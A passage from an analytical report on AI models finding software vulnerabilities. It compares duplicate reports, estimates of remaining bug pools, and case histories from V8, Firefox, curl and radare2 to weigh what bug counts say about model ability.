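Those studies cover a period when people and fuzzers did most of the searching. As AI tools have spread, maintainers have begun to receive several reports of the same flaw within days. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* describes this happening to Willy Tarreau, who maintains HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic among servers. Tarreau says maintainers are gradually abandoning embargoes, during which they and the finder keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. He sees no point in hiding a flaw that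 someone else with a widely available tool could publish the next day.

The Linux kernel's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as public, according to Lbath and colleagues. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Fifteen people also reported the same Windows flaw.

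Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that a report no longer gives maintainers scarce information, because maintainers and attackers can run the same models. Valsorda formerly led the security team for Google's Go programming language. He quotes another developer, William Woodruff, who says that maintainers can now ban someone who sends poor reports and wait for a better report of the same flaw.

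Avery Pennarun, whom Valsorda also quotes, expects this to be temporary. He argues that flaws will become hard to find again once developers release software with fewer of them. Valsorda expects the present situation to last at least as long as the models keep improving. If Pennarun is right, repeated reports of the same flaw should become rarer as the easy flaws run out, unless each new model makes more flaws easy to find.

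These accounts show that quick collisions happen, but not how often, because maintainers have more reason to mention a flaw that was reported three times than one reported once. A fair comparison with the older studies would also have to allow for faster fixes. Lbath and colleagues found that Chrome's developers fixed outside reports in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, and reports that credit an AI system in 16 to 26 days. At a constant rate, a flaw with a 15 per cent chance of rediscovery in 50 days has about a 6 per cent chance in 20 days. Faster fixing could therefore hide a large increase in how often tools find the same flaws.

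### Duplicates as evidence of difficulty

A duplicate report is fairly strong evidence that a flaw is easy for current searchers to find, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a flaw is hard. Suppose people have reported 100 easy flaws and 100 hard ones in a program. Each easy flaw has a 40 per cent chance of being found again before it is fixed, and each hard one has a 5 per cent chance. On average, 45 flaws will have duplicates, and 40 of those will be easy. Of the 155 without duplicates, 60 will also be easy, or nearly two in five.

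A flaw may also have only one report because nobody else searched that code, or because its developers fixed it the next day. An evaluator would need to know who else was searching the same code, with what tools and for how long, before treating such a find as a sign of skill.

How easy a vulnerability is to find also changes with tools and attention. Heartbleed went unreported for years, and then two finders discovered it within days of each other. If five AI agents find an old flaw in the same week, it is easy for those agents to find, but it may have been very hard for the people and fuzzers that searched before them.

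Duplicate findings can lower a system's count of new discoveries even before anyone fixes the flaws. If a system finds 50 valid flaws but other people reported 20 of them a few days earlier, only 30 count as new, although all 50 were still in the code. Recording the 20 duplicates as well gives a better measure of what the system can do, provided the system had no access to the earlier reports.

AI systems may frequently rediscover the same vulnerabilities even when many others remain, because similar models may also miss the same flaws. A related task provides some evidence that models share mistakes. Engineers sometimes run several independently written versions of a program so that one can work when another fails. In a benchmark that Lbath and colleagues cite, three versions written by language models achieved only 43 per cent of the gain expected from independent versions.

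That benchmark tested writing code, not searching it for flaws. But if models also share blind spots when they read code, ten matching reports from people using the same model provide little more evidence about the remaining flaws than one report does. Matching reports from tools as different as a fuzzer and an AI agent would be more informative.

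## Experiments that run different tools on the same code

Google runs both a fuzzer and an AI agent on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript in web pages. The fuzzer, Fuzzilli, generates JavaScript programs and detects crashes. The agent, Big Sleep, uses a language model to review code and write a test case for any bug it finds. In October 2026, Project Zero compared the bugs the two had reported between April, when Big Sleep's automatic searches began, and the end of September.

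Both tools look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli usually picks up a change within a few hours, and Big Sleep reviews new changes once a day. This limits depletion because both tools get a fresh pool of bugs at nearly the same time. If Big Sleep had searched all of V8, it would have gone over code from which fuzzers had been removing bugs for years.

### Three counts from the same six months

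Both tools send their finds through ClusterFuzz, which sorts crashes and files reports in Chrome's bug tracker. Which tool has more finds depends on which of those reports count.

| Reports counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Marked as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep leads in the first row partly because it initially reported many configuration and integration problems, such as a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings that did not yet work properly. These problems are real but have little effect on security. Fuzzilli is well ahead when only vulnerabilities are counted.

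The last row leaves out duplicates, reports of intended behaviour, and reports that no fix refers to. This removes about four fifths of Fuzzilli's vulnerabilities and half of Big Sleep's. ClusterFuzz matches crashes by their chains of function calls, so it can treat two reports of one bug as different bugs if the chains differ slightly. It filed one Fuzzilli report on 11 May and closed it later that day, before any developer had touched it, because the test case had stopped working. Project Zero thinks the test case most likely stopped working because of a fix for another report of the same bug.

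The final difference of eight is small enough to be chance. If each of the 82 vulnerabilities had been equally likely to come from either tool, the leader would typically have had about 45. Project Zero did not compare cost per bug because nobody had tuned either system for it. The counts therefore reflect however much effort Google happened to put into each tool.

### What the overlap implies about the pool

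Project Zero first looked in the tracker for bugs that both tools had reported, and found an overlap of 25 per cent. This method tends to underestimate the overlap, because once developers fix a bug that one tool has reported, the other can no longer find it, even if it would have done so a day later. ClusterFuzz's mistakes in matching crashes may also hide some shared bugs.

Project Zero also ran dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to test how far the tools overlap in theory, and found an overlap of roughly 60 per cent. This may be compatible with the tracker's lower figure. Suppose the tools together find 100 bugs, 60 of which either tool could have found. If quick fixes and missed matches hide 35 of those 60, the tracker shows an overlap of 25.

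The hidden bugs also affect the two counts, because each bug counts for whichever tool reports it first. Fuzzilli starts within hours of a change, so it may get credit for some bugs that Big Sleep would have found on its daily run. New code gives the tools a nearly equal start, but a bug that one tool reports first still doesn't count for the other.

The two-searcher formula can estimate the pool from this overlap, but the result depends on which total the 25 per cent is a share of. Project Zero's summary describes it as an overlap "in the specific bugs reported", which fits three possible totals. The table shows the estimated pool for each, using the counts of 45 and 37. The last column assumes that the 60 per cent from the experiments also applies to these six months.

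| Base of the percentage | Pool at 25% overlap | Pool at 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct bugs found by either tool | 102 | 54 |
| Big Sleep's 45 | 148 | 62 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | 180 | 75 |

The tools found 51 of an estimated 54 vulnerabilities if the higher overlap is used, leaving 3, and 73 of an estimated 180 if the lower one is used, leaving 107. The higher overlap probably better reflects what the tools can do, but it comes from vulnerabilities that somebody had already reported. These are likely to be easier to find than average, which would make the overlap too high and the estimated pool too small. The counts of 45 and 37 may also be too low for estimating the pool, because the filter drops duplicates and can leave a shared bug out of the list of the tool that reported it second.

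Whichever figure is best, the estimate covers only the vulnerabilities that these two tools could have found in six months of new code, not the flaws in older parts of V8. It may also leave out many logic bugs, in which a program breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, and a system built to sort crashes could easily miss them.

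### Three models on one frozen version

If every tool searches the same frozen snapshot of the code, a bug that one tool finds cannot be fixed before the others look for it. The security company Echo used this design to compare three AI models on three open-source libraries (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai the same harness and validation process. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false alarms, and findings about documented behaviour or code that an attacker could not reach.

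Of the 121 issues, only 1 was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and 100 were found by just one. Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo, concluded that "which model is best at finding vulnerabilities?" is the wrong question, because an attacker using one model may find flaws that a defender using another misses.

However, three equally good searchers with no special preferences could have produced almost the same result by luck. Suppose the libraries contain 288 issues, and each searcher has a one-in-six chance of finding each issue. On average, 100 issues would be found by exactly one searcher, 20 by exactly two, and 1.3 by all three. Three runs of the same model could therefore overlap as little as Echo's three models did. Running each model twice would help separate the two explanations. If two Mythos runs share many more issues than a Mythos run shares with a GPT-5.6 Sol run,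 the models differ in what they find.

Chao's method also gives a total of 288. With only three searches, it estimates the number of undiscovered items as the square of the number found once, divided by three times the number found twice. That is 100²/(3 × 20), or about 167, on top of the 121 already found. But Echo calls its 121 items potential issues, and any remaining false alarms are probably mostly among the 100 that only one model reported. If 30 of those were false, the estimated total would fall to about 173.

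Overlap also depends on what a model classifies as a vulnerability. In one widely used package, GLM-5.3 rated an issue critical and Mythos rated it high. GPT-5.6 Sol found the same behaviour but classified it as documented and therefore not a flaw, so a list of its reported flaws would not include it. Later tests showed that the issue's severity was low.

Mythos had the most validated findings, but its search cost about $303, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3. Mitchell reports that GLM-5.3 found validated issues that Mythos missed. The models searched the same snapshot, so they had the same pool of findings, but the result does not show what GPT-5.6 Sol or GLM-5.3 would have found with ten times the money.

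### What more machines can buy

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Spending ten times as much on fuzzing may therefore yield surprisingly few new bugs.

The k/t curve from the growth models predicts this. Suppose each doubling of the total running time yields 20 new bugs. Two machines running for one week do the same work as one machine running for two weeks, so doubling the number of machines also yields 20 more bugs in that week. Four machines find 40 more than one machine, and 1,024 machines find 200 more.

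The same rule helps interpret a gap between two tools on one snapshot. If a new tool found 20 more bugs than this fuzzer, the fuzzer's owner could match it by doubling the number of machines. Matching a lead of 200 would take about a thousand times as many machines. A bigger budget alone may therefore explain a small lead, but it is unlikely to explain a large one.

The rule describes a fuzzer that keeps working in the same way, and a different method may reach bugs that extra machines would practically never find. Team Atlanta won a competition for automated bug-finding systems held by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, the team explains that running more copies of Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java programs, was not enough, because the hard vulnerabilities needed structured, meaningful inputs that random changes could not produce. The team therefore combined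 Jazzer with language-model agents. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that Big Sleep had found its first real-world vulnerability, in the database SQLite, and that Google's researchers also could not find this flaw with traditional fuzzing.

AI agents may not follow the exponential rule. In the Windows test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol found 43 bugs in the last third of its budget, whereas a logarithmic curve based on the second third would have predicted about 13. Grok 4.7 found only 1, whereas the same method would have predicted 3 or 4. One test of two models cannot establish a different law, but it shows that evaluators should measure how the number of bugs an agent finds grows with effort, instead of assuming it follows the curve seen in fuzzing.

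### A second agent in the same engine

In V8, one AI agent also found bugs after another had searched. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes AFuzz, which starts each search from a previously reported bug. It works out the cause of that bug, looks for other places where the same mistake could occur, and writes and runs code to test each suspicion. In about a month on V8, it found 40 bugs, 3 of them duplicates.

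Big Sleep had found one of the old bugs that AFuzz started from. Maglev, one of V8's compilers, stored the number of inputs to an operation in a 16-bit field, which cannot hold a number above 65,535. A program with enough local variables could exceed that limit, and the compiler then silently cut off part of the number. AFuzz found the same mistake in Turboshaft, another of V8's compilers. To trigger it there, a program had to contain two jump tables, each with 33,000 entries that led to the same point, for a total of 66,000.

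The two bugs have the same kind of cause, but the code that contains them and the programs that trigger them are quite different. Park and Yun argue that a fuzzer altering the old test case or a tool searching for similar code would therefore have missed the Turboshaft bug. Big Sleep had searched V8 and found this kind of bug in Maglev, but AFuzz was the first to find the one in Turboshaft.

This shows that Big Sleep had left findable bugs in V8, but not that AFuzz is the better searcher. Big Sleep may have spent little effort on Turboshaft, and AFuzz started with a description of the mistake to look for. Earlier searching had removed one bug from the pool and made a related one easier to find. In general, an earlier searcher sets the detection probability p(i) to zero for the items it removes but can raise it for similar items. A later tool's count therefore depends partly on whether it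 is allowed to read earlier reports.

AFuzz stopped because of its budget, after using about 750 of the 3,146 old bugs that Park and Yun had collected as leads. They also used V8's old bugs to search the JavaScript engines of Firefox and Safari, where AFuzz found 19 more bugs, including one duplicate. As in the comparison of Fuzzilli and Big Sleep, most of the bugs found in V8 were not rewarded as security flaws. Four of the 40 earned bounties, totalling $35,000, and two CVE identifiers were issued.

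### Retests of bugs that one model found

A tester can also restore code to its state before a bug was fixed and test whether another tool finds the bug. The bug stays in the code throughout the test, and the tester already knows what it is. After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, several people used this method to test whether cheaper models could have found the same ones.

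*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, tested models on nine bugs that Mythos had found. Each model received the source code from before the fix and the name of the file to review, but no description of the bug. The tester removed the project's history so the models could not look up the fix there, and chose bugs that were probably too recent to be in their training data. The models still had internet access, but the tester saw no sign that they had used it to cheat.

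OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two cheaper models each found four of the nine bugs without raising false alarms. One of the cheaper models, Google's Gemma 4, had extra attempts because its server kept crashing. Extra attempts can change a score a lot. A model with a one-in-three chance per run of finding each bug would find an average of three of the nine in one run, but about six in three runs. The scores are also very uncertain because there were only nine bugs and one planned run per bug. Four out of nine is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 14 to 79 per cent.

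The larger problem is that the nine bugs all come from Mythos's successes. In the earlier pool of 60 easy and 40 hard items, the weaker tool, A, found 52. On a test built from those 52 items, A would automatically have a perfect score, and the stronger tool, B, would find about 47, or 91 per cent. B would appear slightly worse than A because the test would leave out the 26 items that B can find and A missed.

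A tool's perfect score on the items it found itself is also partly luck. If A searched the same code again, it would find only about 39 of its original 52 items, or 75 per cent. Comparing that with B's 91 per cent would rank the tools correctly. A tester should therefore rerun the original model under the same conditions as the others, but most outsiders could not because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos.

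*Will It Mythos?* also selected bugs in a way that favoured Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models it tested. Before adding a bug, the tester checked that Opus could identify and understand it when pointed directly at it. This helped to remove bad test cases, but it would also have removed any real bug that another model could understand and Opus could not.

### How much of the search remains

Retests also differ in how much of the search they leave to the model. For each of two bugs, Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave small models only the function that contained it. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let the program copy up to 400 bytes into a 96-byte space. All eight models found it, including one that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The other, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, was much harder. To find it, a model had to notice that a comparison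 of two packet numbers gives the wrong answer when they are about two billion apart. Only one of the eight worked out the whole flaw, and another worked out part of it.

For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt also told the models to consider what happens to those comparisons when the numbers wrap around. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* contrasts this hint with the open-ended instruction that Anthropic gave Mythos. Fort, whose company AISLE sells a competing system, acknowledges that his results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous search.

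Models did worse when they had to search the whole file. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes eight runs with each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 40 runs gave a completely correct account of the OpenBSD flaw. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, naming the right function in all eight runs but making it the main finding in only one.

With a different set-up, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, while GPT-5.4 did not. Both models reproduced the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in the cryptography library Botan, but only partly identified the flaws in FFmpeg and the library wolfSSL. Since Opus 4.6 succeeded in one company's test and failed in the other's, a failed retest does not show that a model cannot find a bug.

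Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, reproduced the discovery of its flaw with Opus 4.7, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight model GLM 5.1. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) credits his harness, which makes the models analyse the code, form a hypothesis and test it in separate steps, and does not let them end an investigation by declaring that the code looks fine. He concludes that finding vulnerabilities depends on how one organises the work, not on having the most advanced model. His result is good evidence that these models can recognise the flaw with enough help, but weaker evidence that they would have found it first, because he chose the target knowing that it contained a serious bug.

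*Will It Mythos?* argues that naming the file is not really a hint, since auditors normally go through a project file by file. A model could reach the right file that way, but it would also have to read all the other files, and somebody would have to pay for those runs and check the false alarms. Vidoc Security says scanning one file costs under $30. At $20 per scan, a single pass over a project with 1,000 files would cost $20,000, about as much as Anthropic's entire search of OpenBSD.

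False alarms may cost more than the runs. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of the models the corrected FreeBSD function, three times each. They wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs, often arguing that a length could be negative, which the code does not allow. *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a discussion of the results, compares this test to telling a needle from a single straw rather than finding it in a haystack.

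The corrected function closely resembles the faulty one, so the models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code. But even a much lower rate would matter. If a program has 1,000 functions and one flaw, a model that always finds the flaw but raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound functions will produce about 50 false reports alongside the real one. The same model would get a perfect score on a retest that includes only the faulty function.

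AISLE later tested cheap models on entire codebases without telling them where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports new FreeBSD bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed, and possible bugs in OpenBSD. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the search rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw from the original test, but AISLE did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw from that test. These results are better evidence of what the cheap models can do, because the models had to find the bugs themselves and could get credit for bugs that Mythos had not reported.

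## Software searched by one AI system after another: Firefox, curl and radare2

Outside such experiments, each AI system usually searches code that developers have already fixed after earlier searches. This happened in 2026 in three projects whose maintainers wrote about it. The number of findings rose and then fell in Firefox, fell in curl, and rose in radare2, a free toolkit for analysing compiled programs.

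### Three searches of Firefox

Mozilla had tried language models as code reviewers before 2026, but its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that early models such as GPT-4 raised too many false alarms for large-scale use. The first large set of findings came from Anthropic, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox for two weeks. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reports Claude Opus 4.6 Discovered 22 New Vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026) dates this search to January. Mozilla fixed the 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148.

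Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system. Each job ran on a separate virtual machine and searched one file. Mozilla essentially told the model that this part of the code contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and demonstrate it with a test case. The model could run its tests, so it could discard ideas that did not work. The rest of the pipeline filtered out known bugs and passed new ones to engineers.

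The first experiments with this harness again used Opus 4.6, to look for ways out of the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox runs each website. Mozilla let the model alter the code inside the sandbox to imitate an attacker who had already taken over that process. Opus found many more previously unknown vulnerabilities, but Mozilla doesn't give a number.

Mozilla next switched the pipeline to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released on 21 April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in this first trial, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It rates a flaw high if normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it, and moderate if the victim would also have to do something unusual and complicated.

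The third search used GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that OpenAI introduced on 5 November in *GPT-6 Cyber*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high in severity. The model also showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than had been thought.

| Model | Who ran it | Effort | New vulnerabilities | Rated high |
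|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Two weeks | 22 | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mozilla | Unknown | 271 | 180 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | Unknown | At least 81 | 81 |

Only the figures in the last column are comparable, because OpenAI's figure excludes flaws rated moderate or low. Comparing 81 with 271 would greatly overstate the fall.

### Why the count rose from 14 to 180

Depletion cannot explain this rise, because it would reduce the number of finds. New code is also an unlikely explanation. The two groups of fixes came only two versions apart, and the dozen Mythos finds that Mozilla published as examples include one flaw that had been in Firefox for 15 years and another for 20. Mozilla did not obviously lower its standards either, since it rated 64 per cent of the first group of vulnerabilities high and 66 per cent of the second.

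That leaves the model, the harness and the effort, all of which changed between the two searches. The harness or the effort must account for part of the rise, because Mozilla's pipeline found more flaws using Opus 4.6 after Anthropic's search with the same model had ended. Mozilla credits both better models and better ways of using them.

The monthly totals suggest that the change from Opus to Mythos mattered a great deal. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month during 2025, 60 to 70 a month in both February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The new pipeline was already running with Opus before the April jump. But Mozilla was also expanding the pipeline during those weeks, and it counts bugs when it releases the fixes, which may be some time after a model found them. Nobody can say how much of the rise was due to Mythos without a count of what Opus found in the same pipeline with the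 same effort.

The April total also includes bugs found without Mythos. Besides the 271 bugs, Mozilla fixed 41 that outsiders reported and 111 that its own staff found by other means or fixed in other releases. Roughly a third of those 111 came from Mythos, a third from other models in the same pipeline, and a third from techniques such as fuzzing.

### Why 81 after 180 does not rank the models

By the time GPT-6 Cyber searched Firefox, Mozilla had already fixed everything Mythos found, as well as bugs found by other people. It had also fixed 152 other security bugs in April alone. Mozilla kept searching with AI after that and planned to have models check new changes as developers added them. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) confirmed in November that Mozilla was still using the most advanced models to find and fix flaws.

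The ranking depends on the unknown size of the pool. If Firefox had H high-severity flaws before the Mythos search, and the only change afterwards was that Mozilla fixed the 180 that Mythos found, then Mythos found 180/H of the flaws available to it and GPT-6 Cyber found 81/(H − 180).

| High-severity flaws at the start | Share that Mythos found | Left for GPT-6 Cyber | Share that GPT-6 Cyber found |
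|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60% | 120 | 68% |
| 327 | 55% | 147 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 820 | 10% |

GPT-6 Cyber found a larger share of the flaws available to it than Mythos did if the pool held fewer than 327, and a smaller share if it held more. The removal formula also gives 327, because it assumes that both searches found equal shares. Comparing shares is still unfair to GPT-6 Cyber, since the flaws Mythos missed were probably harder to find.

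Other fixes and new code move the dividing line. If other searchers had removed a further 100 high-severity flaws before GPT-6 Cyber started, its share would be higher than Mythos's for any original pool smaller than about 509. If developers had instead added 100 new flaws, its share would be lower than Mythos's whatever the size of the original pool.

Firefox gained new code in those months. OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026) dates version 159 to 27 October, nine versions and six months after Firefox 150. Version 153 added built-in containers, which keep a user's work and personal browsing separate, and version 159 let the browser's AI assistant watch web pages for changes. The number of versions is a poor measure of how much code changed, because Mozilla moved to a two-week release cycle in September and each version now covers less time. The count also doesn't show how many flaws the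 new code contained.

The version of Firefox that GPT-6 Cyber searched is uncertain. The headline of TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits OpenAI's tools with all 167 security fixes in that release, but the article itself credits them with dozens. Mozilla did not identify the model, so these dozens may or may not be among the 81.

Effort could also account for the difference. OpenAI may have searched for a few days or months, and may have covered all of Firefox or only a few parts. Mozilla's engineers knew the code well and chose where to send Mythos, an advantage an outside team might not have had.

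The fall from 180 to 81 could therefore reflect a weaker model, or an equally good or better model with a smaller pool of remaining flaws or less effort. There is clearer evidence that GPT-6 Cyber is better than OpenAI's earlier models at exploiting flaws. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. That comparison did not include Mythos or measure the ability to find flaws in Firefox.

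Bug counts from Mozilla's public advisories are hard to compare over time because the counting rules changed. In April, Mozilla grouped the memory-safety bugs found by its own staff, so three CVE identifiers covered 316 bugs in Firefox 150. By November it was publishing a separate advisory for each bug. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) counts 167 identifiers for Firefox 159, 108 of them rated high. The three grouped identifiers from April cover nearly twice as many bugs as those 167.

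On 17 November, after OpenAI's announcement, Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026) listed two more high-severity flaws, both reported by Mozilla. Mozilla had written in the spring that it had not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, though it believes the total is finite.

### One confirmed vulnerability in curl

Many tools had searched curl before Mythos did. Curl's developers had run fuzzers and conventional code analysers for years, and specialists had carried out paid audits. AI tools followed, mainly OpenAI's Codex Security and those of the companies AISLE and Zeropath. The AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of those bugs were published as vulnerabilities.

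Stenberg, curl's creator, was supposed to get access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. After several weeks of delay, he agreed to let someone who already had access run the scan. The resulting report, dated 6 May 2026, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

Curl's security team spent several hours checking the five reported vulnerabilities. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. The report also listed about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

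Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that Mythos found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools, and thought any improvement was too small to matter much. He still considered AI tools far better than conventional analysers at finding flaws, and acknowledged that Mythos might do better on other programs.

In the same account, he gave a reason to doubt the comparison. He wrote that the earlier AI tools had naturally led to more fixes because there were more bugs to find then, and easier ones. The remaining bugs had become harder to find as the project fixed the old ones. Because of this depletion, the scan's low count would be unsurprising even if Mythos were clearly the better tool.

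The totals also cover very different amounts of work. The earlier tools together led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months, or some 20 to 40 a month. The single Mythos scan reported about as many bugs as those tools had helped fix in an average two to four weeks. Stenberg did not know what the scan had cost. One reader suggested that the other tools might have had more runs or better instructions.

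The harness may have mattered too. For curl, copies of the model read different files in parallel, and the main session checked each suspected flaw by rereading the code. Mozilla's pipeline required a test case that made the program fail. For curl, that requirement would probably have removed some of the false alarms, and running the code might have exposed flaws that reading missed.

A single find also shows little about ability. Suppose one more scan with an earlier tool would have found one vulnerability on average. A tool twice as productive would find two on average, but by chance it would find one or none about 40 per cent of the time. A tool five times as productive would do so only about 4 per cent of the time. On that assumption, the result is evidence against an enormous advantage for Mythos in that set-up, as Stenberg argued, but not against a large one.

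Soon afterwards, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week searching curl's code in a collaboration with OpenAI, presumably using its models. Stenberg (2026) reported in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* that this led to 22 issues, one of which the project treated as a confirmed vulnerability. The Mythos search had also ended with about twenty issues and one vulnerability. This suggests that the small number of vulnerabilities had more to do with the state of curl's code than with a particular weakness of Mythos, although both numbers are too small to prove it.

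### The flaws that the curl scan missed

By 12 June, curl had 18 vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, including the one from Mythos. Stenberg expected to publish more than 70 during the year, and the total for the first six months was already set to exceed that of the previous three years combined. The following release fixed nine more. In October, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reported another 22, one of them rated high severity. Curl had published only two high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021, and the project brought its release forward because of the new one.

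These three releases add up to 49 vulnerabilities, and the Mythos scan had found one of them. Some of the other 48 may have been in newer code, since the second release alone contained 525 sets of changes, and people may have reported a few before the scan. But curl's vulnerabilities have typically been in the code for years before anyone reports them, so the scan probably missed most of the 48.

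Many people using many tools found dozens of flaws after the scan, although each of the two searches with known results found only one. The scan's low count therefore does not mean that the pool was nearly empty. The later finds also weaken the idea that depletion alone explains the low count, because although the easy flaws may have been gone, existing tools could still find many others.

However, the later reports do not show that other models are better than Mythos. Stenberg did not name the finders of the 22 flaws or their tools, and some may have used Mythos. The flaws also came from an unknown amount of work by an unknown number of people, not from a single search. The October count may also include a backlog, because curl had refused vulnerability reports throughout July and Stenberg expected a queue to have built up.

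Running Mythos on a version of the code from before the earlier AI tools' searches would have separated Mythos's ability from the effects of the fixes that followed them. A reader suggested this kind of comparison, but Stenberg left it to others.

### More finds in the second search of radare2

The radare2 toolkit has more than a million lines of code, and one person, known as pancake, maintains most of it as a hobby (pancake, 2026, *Myths in R2Land*). Early in 2026 he had access to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, and he fixed all the bugs found through it. The code had also been through years of fuzzing and other automated analysis.

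On 10 October, Anthropic announced a scanner for open-source projects, and pancake applied at once. About two weeks later, he received 372 reports, each with steps to reproduce the problem and a crash log or other evidence. He tested them all and noticed no false alarms. He writes that Mythos, the model behind the scanner, found far more bugs than OpenAI's programme had, but he does not say how many that programme found.

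Depletion alone would have made the second count smaller, so something else must have outweighed it. False alarms don't explain the larger count, because pancake reproduced the problems. But a reproducible problem is not necessarily a separate vulnerability. The reports ranged from memory errors to files that make the program reserve too much memory, and several may share a cause. Curl's security team reviewed whether each of five supposed vulnerabilities was a security problem and accepted only one. Nobody has published a similar review of the 372.

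Some of the flaws found in the second search could have been in new code, because radare2 continued to develop between the two searches and AI was bringing in more contributors. New code probably doesn't account for most of them, since it would have had to introduce flaws at a remarkable rate, but this can't be confirmed without knowing when each flaw was introduced.

The other explanations remain possible. The two searches were months apart, so the second benefited from newer technology, whichever company made it. The amount of computing used in each search is unknown. Pancake also gives much of the credit to Anthropic's harness, which builds the program with a tool that detects memory errors, runs it, and checks each find. He thinks his own instructions, which he wrote with the help of an OpenAI model, directed Mythos to some obscure places. This history is good evidence that the second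 search as a whole was more productive than the first, but much weaker evidence that Mythos is a better model than the one OpenAI used.

Pancake used agents built on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Astra and a DeepSeek model to fix the flaws. He also had them work out the pattern behind a flaw and look for it elsewhere in the code, so a single report could lead to four more bugs. The 372 reports grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would require a broader redesign. The later findings don't reflect the agents' skill alone, because the agents had Anthropic's reports to guide their search. AFuzz had a similar advantage in V8 when it started from a bug that Big Sleep had found.

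### The same model in curl and radare2

Mythos searched both curl and radare2 after OpenAI's tools had done so. It found one confirmed vulnerability in curl and filed 372 reports for radare2. Radare2 has about six times as much code as curl, which explains only a small part of this gap.

Much of the gap may come from what was counted. If all of the roughly twenty bugs in the curl report are included, curl had about 11 problems per 100,000 lines and radare2 had at most 37, a difference of about threefold. Counting only curl's one confirmed vulnerability makes the difference more than sixtyfold, but this compares a flaw that a security team had accepted with radare2 reports that had only been checked to be real.

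The threefold difference has several plausible causes. Curl had been through more audits, and its developers had added general protections, such as limits on buffer size, that prevent many memory errors at once. Such protections can remove flaws from the pool without anyone finding them one by one. In Firefox, for example, Mozilla had frozen certain basic objects in the browser's privileged code because researchers kept using them to escape the sandbox. AI models later tried this route many times and failed, according to Mozilla's logs.

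The scanner that searched radare2 also ran the program, while the curl scan relied on reading the code. The model or the harness may also have improved in the five months between the two searches. The two histories are not enough to separate these causes.

A single project's history can still disprove a general claim. The radare2 reports show that a later search doesn't always find less than an earlier one, and curl's October release shows that a scan finding only one flaw doesn't mean that few remain. To show which model is better, a tester would have to change only the model.

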